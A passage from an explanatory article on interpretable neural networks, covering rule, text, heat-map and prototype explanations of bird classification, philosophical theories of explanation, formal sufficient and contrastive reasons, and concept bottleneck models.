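# Neural networks designed to explain their predictions: rules, text and visual explanations, and their cost in accuracy

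## Built-in interpretability and explanations added afterwards

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into a prediction. Most return only the prediction, so a radiologist who gets the word "malignant", or a judge who gets a risk score, cannot see why the network produced it. Interpretable neural networks are meant to give the reason along with the prediction, as a logical rule, as words, or as a picture or plot. Some researchers build the reason into the computation that produces the prediction, while others leave the network unchanged and add a separate method that explains it after training.

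### From pixels to a prediction

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the colour values of a photograph's pixels. Each unit, or neuron, in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first. The last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities: P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k), where S_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes. If three bird species have logits of 4, 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of about 0.84.

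The weights start as random numbers. During training, the network processes examples that people have labelled with the right answer, and a loss function measures how far off its predictions are. The usual loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class, which is 0.17 for a probability of 0.84 and 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. The training program uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, then moves all the weights a small step that way. It repeats this many times, and nothing in the procedure favours weights that a person could read.

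A person can read the weights of a very simple model. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) start from a single-layer model whose logit for class c is S_c = w_c · I + b_c, where I is the pixel values, w_c the weights for class c and b_c a constant. A pixel with a large weight matters a lot for class c, whatever the image. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on all the others, so a person can't read the weights this way. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in an ordinary network also connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions.

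Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested explanations added afterwards to language models, which are networks that predict the next word of a text. They set one weight at a time to zero, noted where the predictions changed, and had another language model briefly describe the places where the weight matters. A description passed if restoring the weight only at those places recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it only everywhere else recovered no more than a quarter. In Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model, 12% of the sampled weights had a description that passed on the text it was based on, but only 0.4% had one that passed reliably on new text. The new-text figure for a second ordinary model was 1.5%. A single weight may be the wrong unit to explain, since groups of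 weights can have clearer functions. But the drop from 12% to 0.4% also shows how easily a description can seem right on the text it was based on and fail on new text.

### A test for built-in reasons

A black-box model is one whose computation a person cannot follow from input to output. A post-hoc explanation of such a model comes from a separate method applied after training, such as a simpler model that imitates the first. A model is interpretable by design when everything in its explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction.

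Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, turn this difference into a test by requiring that changing the explanatory part change the output. If a network predicts a bird's species from an internal score for "black crown", lowering that score must alter the logits. Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues, in *Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models*, draw a similar line. They call interpretability strong when the readable component feeds the output directly, and weak when it acts only indirectly, for instance through the training loss. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, put more weight on timing and require the network to give its explanation at the same time as its prediction. Timing alone is a weak requirement, because a network that prints a sentence next to its label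 meets it even if the label would have been the same with any other sentence.

The stricter test has gaps too. Every weight in a black-box model passes it, so the test must also require that the part mean something to a person. A model can pass even when much of the information reaches the output through a side channel, which bypasses the named parts. Gao and colleagues still count hybrids with such a channel as intrinsic, though they grant that the explanations in these designs match the computation less closely. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. Their example is attention, a mechanism that gives different weights to different words of a network's input. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on that view.

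### Faithfulness and plausibility

The same paper distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing a person finds it, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious, but the highlights would not describe how the model reached its answers. They consider the worst case to be a judge believing a plausible but unfaithful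 explanation.

A third quantity, fidelity, is the share of inputs on which a stand-in model gives the same output as the network. It is easy to measure but does not guarantee faithfulness. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race directly. Both correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in built on race can match the predictions closely and attribute them to a factor that the original model never used.

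Explanations also differ in range. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the label given to a photograph, while a global explanation covers the whole model.

### A shared set of bird photographs

Many experiments on these questions use the same collection of photographs, called CUB. It holds 11,788 images of 200 bird species, about 60 for most species (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Paid online workers drew a box around each bird, marked the positions of 15 body parts and answered 28 questions about features such as belly colour and bill shape. Their answers give 312 yes-or-no attributes per image. Other researchers later added five sentences per image. Researchers can therefore use the attributes as a vocabulary for rules and the sentences as training text for written explanations. Identifying the species is hard, because some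 sparrow species look nearly identical even to expert bird watchers. The first full system of Wah and colleagues named the right species for 10.3% of uncropped images; by 2016 a specialised network reached 84%.

CUB has two known weaknesses. Wah and colleagues warn that the attribute and part labels contain more errors and are more subjective than the species labels. Caltech, which hosts the data, warns that some images also appear in ImageNet, a large collection on which developers often train image networks first. A network may therefore have already been trained on some of the test photographs, which can make its accuracy look better than it is.

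### Four explanations of one photograph

One example is a network that correctly classifies a photograph of a Kentucky warbler, a small yellow and black songbird. Published systems provide a rule and a sentence for this species, but the closest published examples of the other two formats are for other birds.

The rule comes from Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*. Their system first predicts attributes from the image and then the species from the attributes. The resulting rule is:

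Kentucky warbler ↔ size 5–9 inches ∧ main colour yellow ∧ legs buff ∧ crown black

Here ↔ means "if and only if" and ∧ means "and". The rule applies to every photograph of the species, and the 200 rules together form a global explanation. The method also produces a local formula, which lists the relevant attributes that are present or absent in one image. The attribute scores feed the species prediction, so they pass the test of Gao and colleagues, but the formula is a summary that the method compiles from the network's behaviour. It does not show how the network got from pixels to "crown black". It also rounds every attribute score to yes or no at 0.5, so 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. The published rule for the hooded warbler has the same colour terms for body, legs and crown, but includes a yellow forehead instead of the size. A bird with all five attributes satisfies both rules, so the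 rules alone do not determine which species is predicted.

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) presents a system that writes a sentence for the same species, stating that the bird is a Kentucky warbler because it is "a yellow bird with a black cheek patch and a black crown". This is easier to read than the rule, but it does not describe how the model computed the label. The text generator receives the predicted label and features of the image as inputs, and its sentence does not affect the label. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their sentences justifications, which set out how the visible evidence fits the label, rather than introspection, which would explain how the model reached it. When they gave the generator photographs of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole with the false label "painted bunting", a very colourful species,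 the sentences included colours that were not in the photographs.

Their test with people shows that approval is weak evidence of faithfulness. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences of five systems on 91 photographs, and the full system came first with an average rank of 2.78. A system that writes from the species label alone, without access to the photograph, came second at 2.92. The sample is small, but one would expect such a near tie if the experts were judging plausibility.

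A heat map colours each pixel by its influence on the prediction. Simonyan and colleagues measure this influence as the derivative of the class logit with respect to each pixel, which is how much the logit would change if the pixel changed slightly. On the warbler, the bright area might cover the head, but the map would not show whether the evidence was the black of the crown, the shape of the bill or the edge between bird and background. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same.

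In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the maps for several images, including a photograph of a junco, a small bird. Plain derivatives and GradCAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer, passed the test because their maps changed. The maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant, stayed the same however many layers were randomised. Two other methods still showed the bird's outline, but their positive and negative values lost all relation to the original ones. Someone judging by eye could therefore have accepted a heat map from a network with random weights.

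The fourth format compares the image with stored examples, called prototypes. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that keeps ten prototypes per species, each the network's internal representation of a small patch from a training photograph. The network compares every region of a new image with every prototype, keeps the best match for each prototype, and adds up the weighted similarity scores to get the logits. In the paper's example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the best match with a stored clay-colored sparrow head scored 3.954, against 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. For the warbler, the explanation would be a crop of its head beside a crop from a training photograph, with their similarity score. The scores enter the logits directly, so this format passes the test too. But the score measures closeness in an internal space whose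 dimensions have no names, so the reader has to guess how the two heads are alike.

### From extracted rules to redesigned networks

Research on explaining neural networks is older than deep learning. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) dates the start of rule extraction to the late 1980s. In 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed the classification that most later surveys follow. Decompositional methods derive rules for the individual units inside a network, while pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its inputs and outputs. Both kinds had problems as networks grew. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) notes that the rules for a deep network can become very complicated.

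After deep networks became the dominant method for image recognition after 2012, research on explanations shifted to visual ones. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of an image and observed how the classification changed. Simonyan and colleagues published their derivative maps within weeks. General-purpose post-hoc tools appeared in 2016 and 2017, including LIME and SHAP, which estimate how important each input feature is to any model's prediction. The US defence research agency, DARPA, started a programme on explainable AI in 2017.

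Rudin protested against this direction in a paper that circulated from late 2018 and appeared in final form in 2019. She called on developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions such as bail and medical treatment and to use interpretable models instead, and she disputed that this must reduce accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, criticized review papers for still failing to separate explaining black boxes from using interpretable models.

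Researchers have since returned to built-in interpretability, now in language models as well. OpenAI trained small language models in which the great majority of weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the part of such a model that carries out a simple task is roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with a comparable training loss. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable descriptions for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of these sparse models and 9.6% in another group's, compared with 0.4% and 1.5% in the ordinary models. OpenAI acknowledges that its sparse models are much smaller than leading systems and that large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted.

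## What an explanation has to do: philosophical accounts and formal definitions

A rule, a sentence, a heat map and a row of prototypes each give some answer to why a network labelled a bird a Kentucky warbler. How good the answer is depends on what an explanation has to achieve. Philosophers of science had argued about this for decades before deep networks existed, and computer scientists have since defined some of the same requirements precisely enough for a program to test.

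### Deriving the label from a law

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treat an explanation as a deductive argument. Its premises are general laws and statements about the particular circumstances, and its conclusion describes the event being explained. In their example, the mercury in a thermometer first drops and then rises when the thermometer is plunged into hot water. The circumstances are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat slowly. It follows that the glass expands first, making room for the mercury to drop, and that the mercury then expands more than the glass and rises.

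Such an argument has to meet four conditions. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need at least one law, the premises must be testable, and they must be true. If later observations refute a premise that once had strong evidence, the argument was never an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim add that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who knew the premises in time could have predicted the event. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" fails this test, since many cars with a blown tyre stay upright.

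Logical rules are the format closest to this account. The rule for the Kentucky warbler serves as the law, the attributes in the photograph are the circumstances, and the label follows from the two. The condition of truth is harder to meet, because a bird can satisfy the published rules for both the Kentucky warbler and the hooded warbler, while the network gives it only one label. At least one of the two rules must therefore be false of the network.

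Another difficulty is deciding which regularities count as laws, which *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* lists among the account's most vexing problems. The same difficulty arises with networks, where a rule based on race, as in Rudin's re-arrest example, would let someone derive the prediction, but from the wrong grounds.

Many rules about networks are also statistical, for instance that most birds with certain attributes get a certain label. Hempel and Oppenheim left such laws aside. According to Sober, Hempel later held that a hypothesis cannot explain an event to which it gives a probability below 0.5, and other philosophers disagreed. Sober proposes a comparative limit: a hypothesis cannot explain why one event happened rather than another unless it makes the first more probable than the second. If 40% of the bird photographs with certain attributes get label A and 25% get label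 B, these attributes cannot explain label A under Hempel's limit, but under Sober's they may still explain why a bird got A rather than B.

### Information about causes

David Lewis asks for less in *Causal Explanation*, where he writes that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. The causal history of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, along with everything that brought these about. People who name different items as "the cause" need not disagree, because each may be interested in a different part of the same history.

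The causal history of a network's label includes every pixel, weight and intermediate value, as well as the training photographs that shaped the weights. True information about any of these counts as explanatory, so heat maps and prototypes can qualify as well as rules. Even very weak information counts. Lewis defends the doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue", since this at least rules out the possibility that the opium is inert and someone secretly gave the patient another drug.

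Because so much counts as an explanation, Lewis lists ways an explanation can be bad instead of drawing a line between explanations and everything else. The information may be false, or true but too weak. It may be already known to everyone, concern a part of the history the listener does not care about, or come in a form the listener cannot understand. It may also be right by luck, when the person explaining had no good reason to believe it. Written justifications are prone to this last fault. The system of Hendricks and colleagues may mention a black crown that did influence the label, but the text generator does not trace that influence.

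Lewis also denies that an explanation is better for matching what the listener hoped to hear. Someone who suspects the CIA is behind every event should hear about the CIA only when it was involved. For neural networks, this means plausibility has no value in itself, although an explanation nobody believes informs no one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, all the main accounts of explanation agree that a bird guide's description of a species explains nothing of interest to biologists. "A yellow bird with a black crown" does not explain why the species looks that way, but it can explain a classification if the colour and the crown helped cause it.

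### Why this label rather than that one

Many why-questions contain a comparison, which may be unstated. Lewis explains that he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, because Monash University invited him. He also went because he likes places where he has good friends, but that would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford, so it does not explain why he went to Melbourne instead. On his account, the answer must be part of the history of what happened, but must not be something that would have been part of the history of the alternative.

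Lipton objects in *Making a Difference* that Lewis's test accepts too many causes as explanations. If Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it would pass the test. Yet it would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton therefore looks for an actual difference: a cause of what happened, together with the absence of anything corresponding in the other case. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes this requirement under Lipton's name for it, the Difference Condition.

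The choice of alternative, which Lipton calls the foil, changes which cause explains the event. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but not why India had one when another drought-stricken country did not. India's lack of food reserves might explain that. Lipton leaves open how to define "corresponding" and what to do when several differences have opposing effects. The second problem is common in neural networks, where thousands of small differences separate two logits.

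The colours that the two published warbler rules share cannot explain why a bird was labelled "Kentucky warbler" rather than "hooded warbler". The hooded warbler's rule also requires a yellow forehead. If the bird in the photograph lacks one, that is the kind of difference Lipton asks for, but it is not in the Kentucky warbler's rule. A rule can therefore be a good basis for deriving a label without explaining why the bird got that label rather than another.

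Prototype networks suit this question better, because they give similarity scores for the competing species side by side. Heat maps usually show one class at a time, which is how two maps of the same dog, for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", could look alike. In a single-layer model, one can compute the contrast exactly. With I for the pixel values, w for the weights and b for the constants, the difference between the logits of classes c and d is

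S_c − S_d = (w_c − w_d) · I + (b_c − b_d).

A pixel that adds equally to both logits drops out, however large its effect on each.

*Contrastive Explanation* gives two reasons why people ask questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?" The foil, Q, shows the explainer what the questioner expected, and therefore what the questioner does not yet understand. The answer is also simpler for both sides because it can leave out everything that P and Q share. Philosophers disagree about whether scientific explanations are contrastive. In *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, Shan describes the views that all of them are, that none of them genuinely are, and, for compatibilists, that the dispute is merely linguistic.

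### Interventions and the listener

According to the philosopher James Woodward, an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed under interventions, which are changes to one variable that affect the outcome only through that variable. Clean interventions are often impossible in medicine or economics, but a programmer can set any internal value of a network by hand and run the rest of the computation again. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing a concept's predicted value, such as the score for "red", with a constant to estimate the concept's average effect on the label. Woodward's account therefore supports using named internal variables. It also provides the reasoning behind the test for built-in reasons, in which a change to the explanatory part must change the output.

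Tim Miller's 2019 review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought findings from philosophy and psychology to AI researchers. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, pick a few causes out of many, and fit their explanations to the listener. Miller defines a model's interpretability as how well a person can understand what caused its decisions, so it depends on the person as well as the model. A complete list of a network's weights and intermediate values would contain all the causes inside the network, but no listener could use it.

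### Sufficient reasons

Computer scientists have formalized one part of this as a sufficient reason, a set of input features whose values keep the prediction the same when the other features vary in a stated way. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) distinguish three versions in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. Let x be the input, S a set of its features, and z an input that supplies values for the features outside S.

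- **Baseline:** z is one fixed input, such as an all-black image. S is sufficient if the mixture of x and z gets the same label as x.
- **Probabilistic:** z comes from a stated probability distribution. S is sufficient if the label stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerance.
- **Robust:** z can be any input in a stated region around x. S is sufficient if the label stays the same for all of them.

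An invented classifier with three yes-or-no features shows the differences. It labels a bird a Kentucky warbler if the bird is yellow (x1) and has a black crown (x2) or a black cheek patch (x3). As a formula, f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3). The bird in question has all three features, so the input is (1,1,1) and the output is 1. For the robust version, let the features outside S take any values:

| Features held at 1 | Least favourable values of the others | Output | Sufficient? |
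|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | 0 | no |
| {2} | x1 = 0 | 0 | no |
| {3} | x1 = 0 | 0 | no |
| {1,2} | x3 = 0 | 1 | yes |
| {1,3} | x2 = 0 | 1 | yes |
| {2,3} | x1 = 0 | 0 | no |

The minimal sufficient reasons, which would stop being sufficient if any feature were dropped, are {1,2} and {1,3}. Being yellow with a black crown is enough for the bird to get its label, and so is being yellow with a black cheek patch.

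The other versions can give different answers for the same bird. With the baseline (0,0,0), the minimal reasons are again {1,2} and {1,3}. With the baseline (0,1,0), a bird that already has a black crown, yellow alone is enough. If the other features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, holding x1 at 1 preserves the label in three cases out of four, so yellow alone is a sufficient reason for δ = 0.25 but not for δ = 0.1. Stating that some features "suffice" is therefore incomplete without specifying how the others may vary. The same is true of a rationale, a selection of words given as the reason for a text classifier's decision.

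### Contrastive sets

A contrastive set is a set of features that can be changed, with the others held fixed, to give a different label. At (1,1,1), setting x1 to 0 flips the output, so {1} is contrastive. Changing only x2 has no effect because the cheek patch still counts, and changing only x3 has no effect either. Changing both x2 and x3 flips the output, so the minimal contrastive sets are {1} and {2,3}.

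These two families determine each other. A hitting set of a family shares at least one member with every set in the family. Each minimal sufficient reason must contain feature 1, to hit {1}, and either 2 or 3, to hit {2,3}, so the minimal sufficient reasons are {1,2} and {1,3}. Conversely, the minimal sets that hit both {1,2} and {1,3} are {1} and {2,3}.

This holds for robust sufficient reasons in general. If S shares no feature with some contrastive set T, changing T while holding S fixed can flip the output, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some change to the features outside S flips the output, so those features form a contrastive set that shares no feature with S. S is therefore sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive set. The same argument works with the roles of sufficient and contrastive sets exchanged.

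Sufficient reasons resemble Hempel and Oppenheim's derivations, since the listed features guarantee the conclusion. Contrastive sets are closer to Woodward's account, because they list the changes that would alter the outcome. The hitting-set result connects the two for a single prediction, but it does not quite capture Lipton's contrast. With 200 species, a change may flip the label to any of the other 199, so explaining the prediction against one foil requires the stricter condition that the label flip to that species.

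Sufficient reasons hold features at their exact values, so they guarantee little about similar inputs. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) generalise them to logical formulas that can relate several features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level. Every input that satisfies the formula provably gets the same class. Their program starts with a sample, uses a logic solver to prove that the network cannot give that sample another class, and extracts a more general condition from the proof. In a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features, this took about 0.04 seconds per patient. One variant produced formulas with 51 inequalities on average. Reducing these to about four took 17 seconds, and for a digit classifier with 784 inputs the reduction did not finish within the two-hour limit. Such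 a formula is close to a law in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, since it is general and true of the network, but the unreduced formulas are too long for most readers.

### Why the smallest reason is hard to find

People usually want the smallest sufficient reason, since the set of all features is always sufficient and explains nothing. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding it is hard for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. For baseline reasons, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Checking whether one set is sufficient takes a single run of the network, but n features have 2^n subsets.

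Robust reasons are harder, because checking even one set of features means confirming that no change to the other features alters the label. Finding the smallest such set is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that researchers widely believe to be harder than NP. Finding the smallest probabilistic reason requires determining how often the label changes, and is hard for NP^PP, another class above NP.

Approximating the smallest set is also hard in general. For baseline and probabilistic reasons over n features, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set at most n^(1−ε) times as large as the smallest, for any ε above zero. Such a guarantee would be barely better than returning all n features, which is at most n times as large as the smallest non-empty set. For robust reasons, guaranteeing a factor of n^(1/2−ε) is Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

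These statements concern the worst case over all networks and inputs. As Bassan and colleagues note, they do not directly apply to the running time of heuristics, which may find small sets quickly on the networks people use. However, heuristics do not guarantee that the set they find is the smallest, and often do not guarantee even that it is sufficient.

The theorems also allow a more modest goal. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) look for a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any single feature were removed, even if a different set might be smaller. Their procedure starts with all the features and goes through them in turn, removing each one unless the remaining set would no longer be sufficient. In the warbler example, it keeps x1, removes x2 and keeps x3, which gives {1,3}. In reverse order, it gives {1,2}. The procedure needs only one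 check per feature, although each check can itself be hard.

They illustrate a check on a small network that, for the input (0,1,1), gives class 2 a score of 46 and class 1 a score of 15. They hold the second and third features at 1 and let the first range from 0 to 1. A hidden neuron with weights 2, 2 and 1 then receives between 3 and 5. Propagating such intervals to the output gives scores of 46 to 55 for class 2 and 15 to 22 for class 1. These ranges do not overlap, so the two fixed features are sufficient for the network to predict class 2.

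For larger networks, they merge neurons that behave alike, bound the resulting error, and test the smaller network. Any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. A set that fails the test may still be sufficient for the original, so the program enlarges the smaller network step by step and tests again. In their experiments, the heuristic methods used for comparison mostly returned sets that were not sufficient.

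### Training a network to give sufficient reasons

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* instead trains the network to produce the set itself. The method, sufficient subset training (SST), adds a second output to the classifier. For each input x, the network returns class probabilities, h1(x), and a number between 0 and 1 for every feature, h2(x). The features that score at least 0.5 form the set S.

During training, the program runs each example through the network twice. The first pass gives the prediction and S. For the second pass, the program keeps the features in S, replaces all the others and checks whether the prediction survives. The loss has three terms:

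L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card

L_pred is the usual penalty for a wrong label. L_faith penalises a second prediction that differs from the first, and L_card is the sum of the scores in h2(x), which keeps the set small. The constants λ and ξ set the balance among the three terms. Without L_card, the network could select everything, but too large a weight on it shrinks the set until it no longer supports the label.

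The replacement values depend on the version of sufficiency. They are constants for baseline reasons and random draws for probabilistic reasons. For robust reasons, the program runs an adversarial attack, which searches for small changes outside S that alter the prediction. Two passes double the computation needed for training, and the attack adds more.

The researchers compared SST with three post-hoc methods (Anchors, SIS and a gradient search) applied to ordinary networks. They used images of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and large ones (ImageNet). The table gives the average size of the set as a percentage of the input, followed by the percentage of test images for which the set stayed sufficient under attack.

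| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0 / 97.5 | 20.9 / 86.5 | 20.3 / 88.9 |
| SIS | 2.4 / 98.1 | 0.9 / 84.6 | 0.2 / 77.3 |
| Gradient search | 40.4 / 97.6 | 60.7 / 92.4 | 79.0 / 90.9 |
| SST | 1.4 / 99.3 | 13.0 / 90.4 | 0.5 / 80.9 |

SST returns the smallest and most reliable sets only on the MNIST digits. On photographs, it falls between methods that return tiny, less reliable sets and methods that return large, more reliable ones. Its clearest advantage is speed. On ImageNet, it took about 0.0001 seconds per image, while the post-hoc methods took two to four and a half minutes. Accuracy rose by 0.15% on MNIST but fell by 1.96% on CIFAR-10 and 4.7% on ImageNet.

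For text, the researchers used film reviews and pairs of sentences whose logical relation the network had to classify. Accuracy fell by less than 1%, but the sets of selected words were large. SST kept about half of each text when random words replaced the rest. When a mask symbol replaced the other words, SST's sets for film reviews were sufficient 98.05% of the time, compared with 97.89% for SIS, which selected fewer words. For sentence pairs, the rates were 95.88% for SST and 49.29% for SIS.

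The results of the digit experiments also depended heavily on the definition. The sets from Anchors held up in 97.5% of cases under attack, but in only 16% when black replaced all the other pixels. The attacks made only small changes, of at most 0.12 per pixel, whereas blacking out most of an image produces one unlike anything in the training data.

The SST figures have several limitations. These sets lack the guarantee that verification provides, because an attack may fail to flip the label even when some other change would. The comparison also involves different networks. SST trains its network on masked images, so part of its advantage may come from learning to cope with missing pixels. With random replacement values, the average set for a digit was 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, which is too few for a person to recognise the digit. The same network selects the pixels and then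 classifies them, and nothing in the loss prevents it from selecting pixels whose positions reveal the label.

SST also fails the strict test of whether reasons are built in. The network makes its prediction in the first pass, on the full input, so changing h2(x) would not change the prediction. Di Marino and colleagues would call this weak interpretability, because the explanation influences the prediction only through training. SST's advantage is that anyone can check a given set by masking the rest of the image and running the network again.

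### Agreement between the user and the model

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that, unlike those above, involves a person. Under this definition, a system is interpretable to a user who can interact with it and correctly forecast its outputs. In the paper's example, Donald Duck has lost the manual for his thermostat, which has a wheel with eight positions and a display. At position 6 the display shows 1 and he is too hot. He infers that a higher position means more heat and a lower number on the display. He turns the wheel to 4 and correctly expects to be comfortable. He knows nothing about the electronics, but his reasoning about heat leads to the same result as the thermostat's mechanism.

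*Foundations of Interpretable Models* gives this idea, called inference equivariance, a general form. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's variables into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

A model is interpretable if two procedures give the same result for every input. In the first, the model computes an output and someone translates it. In the second, someone translates the input and the user works out the answer from that translation. For example, if a digit's features translate into "not a one, not red" and the user concludes "even", the model's output must also translate into "even". If the results agree for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable, so interpretability is a matter of degree.

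This is fidelity with the user's mental model as the stand-in, and it has the same weakness, since a user could predict every output correctly and still be wrong about how the model works. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the ability to predict outputs "essential (but not enough)" and add three conditions. The model must discard input details irrelevant to the task. Its variables must mean the same as the user's, so that "red" covers the same objects for both. It must also have a form that the user can reason with.

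The last condition makes explicit that interpretability depends on the user. For example, a student who can only think in weighted sums cannot reproduce a model whose output is likely to be 1 when exactly one of two features is present, because each feature raises the output when alone and lowers it when the other is present. A researcher who can add a term for both features occurring together can reproduce it, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student. The student could still follow the warbler classifier, which gives two points for yellow and one for each black mark, and applies the label at three points or more.

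Checking agreement on every input is infeasible for images, since even a picture of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels has 2^100 versions, about 10^30. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* reduces the problem by having the model predict from a small number of yes-or-no concepts. With ten concepts, there are only 1,024 combinations to check. The check is complete only if no information bypasses the concepts to influence the prediction. Experiments with users are needed to find out whether people can in fact forecast a model's outputs.

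*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* points out that post-hoc explanations rely on a stand-in for the original model, so the stand-in has to match that model and the user has to be able to follow the stand-in.

### One definition for every format

Lewis's account covers all four formats because each can give some true information about causes, but it rules out very little. The formal definitions are stricter and fit fewer formats.

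A heat map based on derivatives may not show which features are sufficient for a prediction. The warbler classifier assigns its label when a bird is yellow (x1) and has at least one of two black marks (x2 and x3). For inputs of 0 and 1, this rule gives the same outputs as f = x1(x2 + x3 − x2x3). At (1,1,1), where all three features are present, the derivative of f is 1 for x1 and 0 for both x2 and x3, because either black mark makes the other redundant. The heat map would highlight only yellow, although yellow alone does not guarantee the label. Covering one feature at a time would give the same result. Both methods correctly describe the effect of changing a single feature, but they do not show that at least one black mark is required.

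| Format | Do the stated grounds guarantee the label? | Do they answer "why this label rather than that one"? | Can a user forecast outputs from them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Yes, where the rule is true of the network | Only together with the other class's rule | Yes, if the user can recognise the attributes |
| Written justification | No | Only if the network used the difference it names | Not reliably |
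| Heat map | No | Only if it shows the difference between two logits | Rarely |
| Prototypes | Yes, given all scores and weights | Yes, by comparing scores | Only if the user judges similarity as the network does |

Kevin Murphy, who wrote a standard machine learning textbook, has said that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. Barbiero and colleagues reply in their 2026 paper that a definition can be universal if it treats the user as one of its variables. Their definition achieves this partly by excluding methods that score individual pixels, decision trees that work on raw pixels, and concept-based networks in which a deep network makes the final step from concepts to label. Many published systems that their developers call interpretable are of these kinds. The word "interpretable" in a paper therefore means little unless the authors specify for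 whom the system is interpretable and by which test.

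## Concept layers: predicting through named attributes

Rules, sentences and pictures can help a user forecast a model's outputs only if the model's variables mean something to that user. The rule for the Kentucky warbler needs a variable for "crown black", and a sentence that mentions a black crown describes the computation only if some part of the network represents that property. Heat maps and prototypes don't name properties, so readers have to name them themselves. A concept layer is a part of the network that holds one number for each named property, such as "black crown" or "yellow forehead", and the network computes the label from these numbers.

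Researchers built attribute-based systems for recognising faces and animals as early as 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* with a method that works for almost any network. They gave one layer a single neuron for each concept and trained each neuron to match its concept.

### Two predictors and three ways to train them

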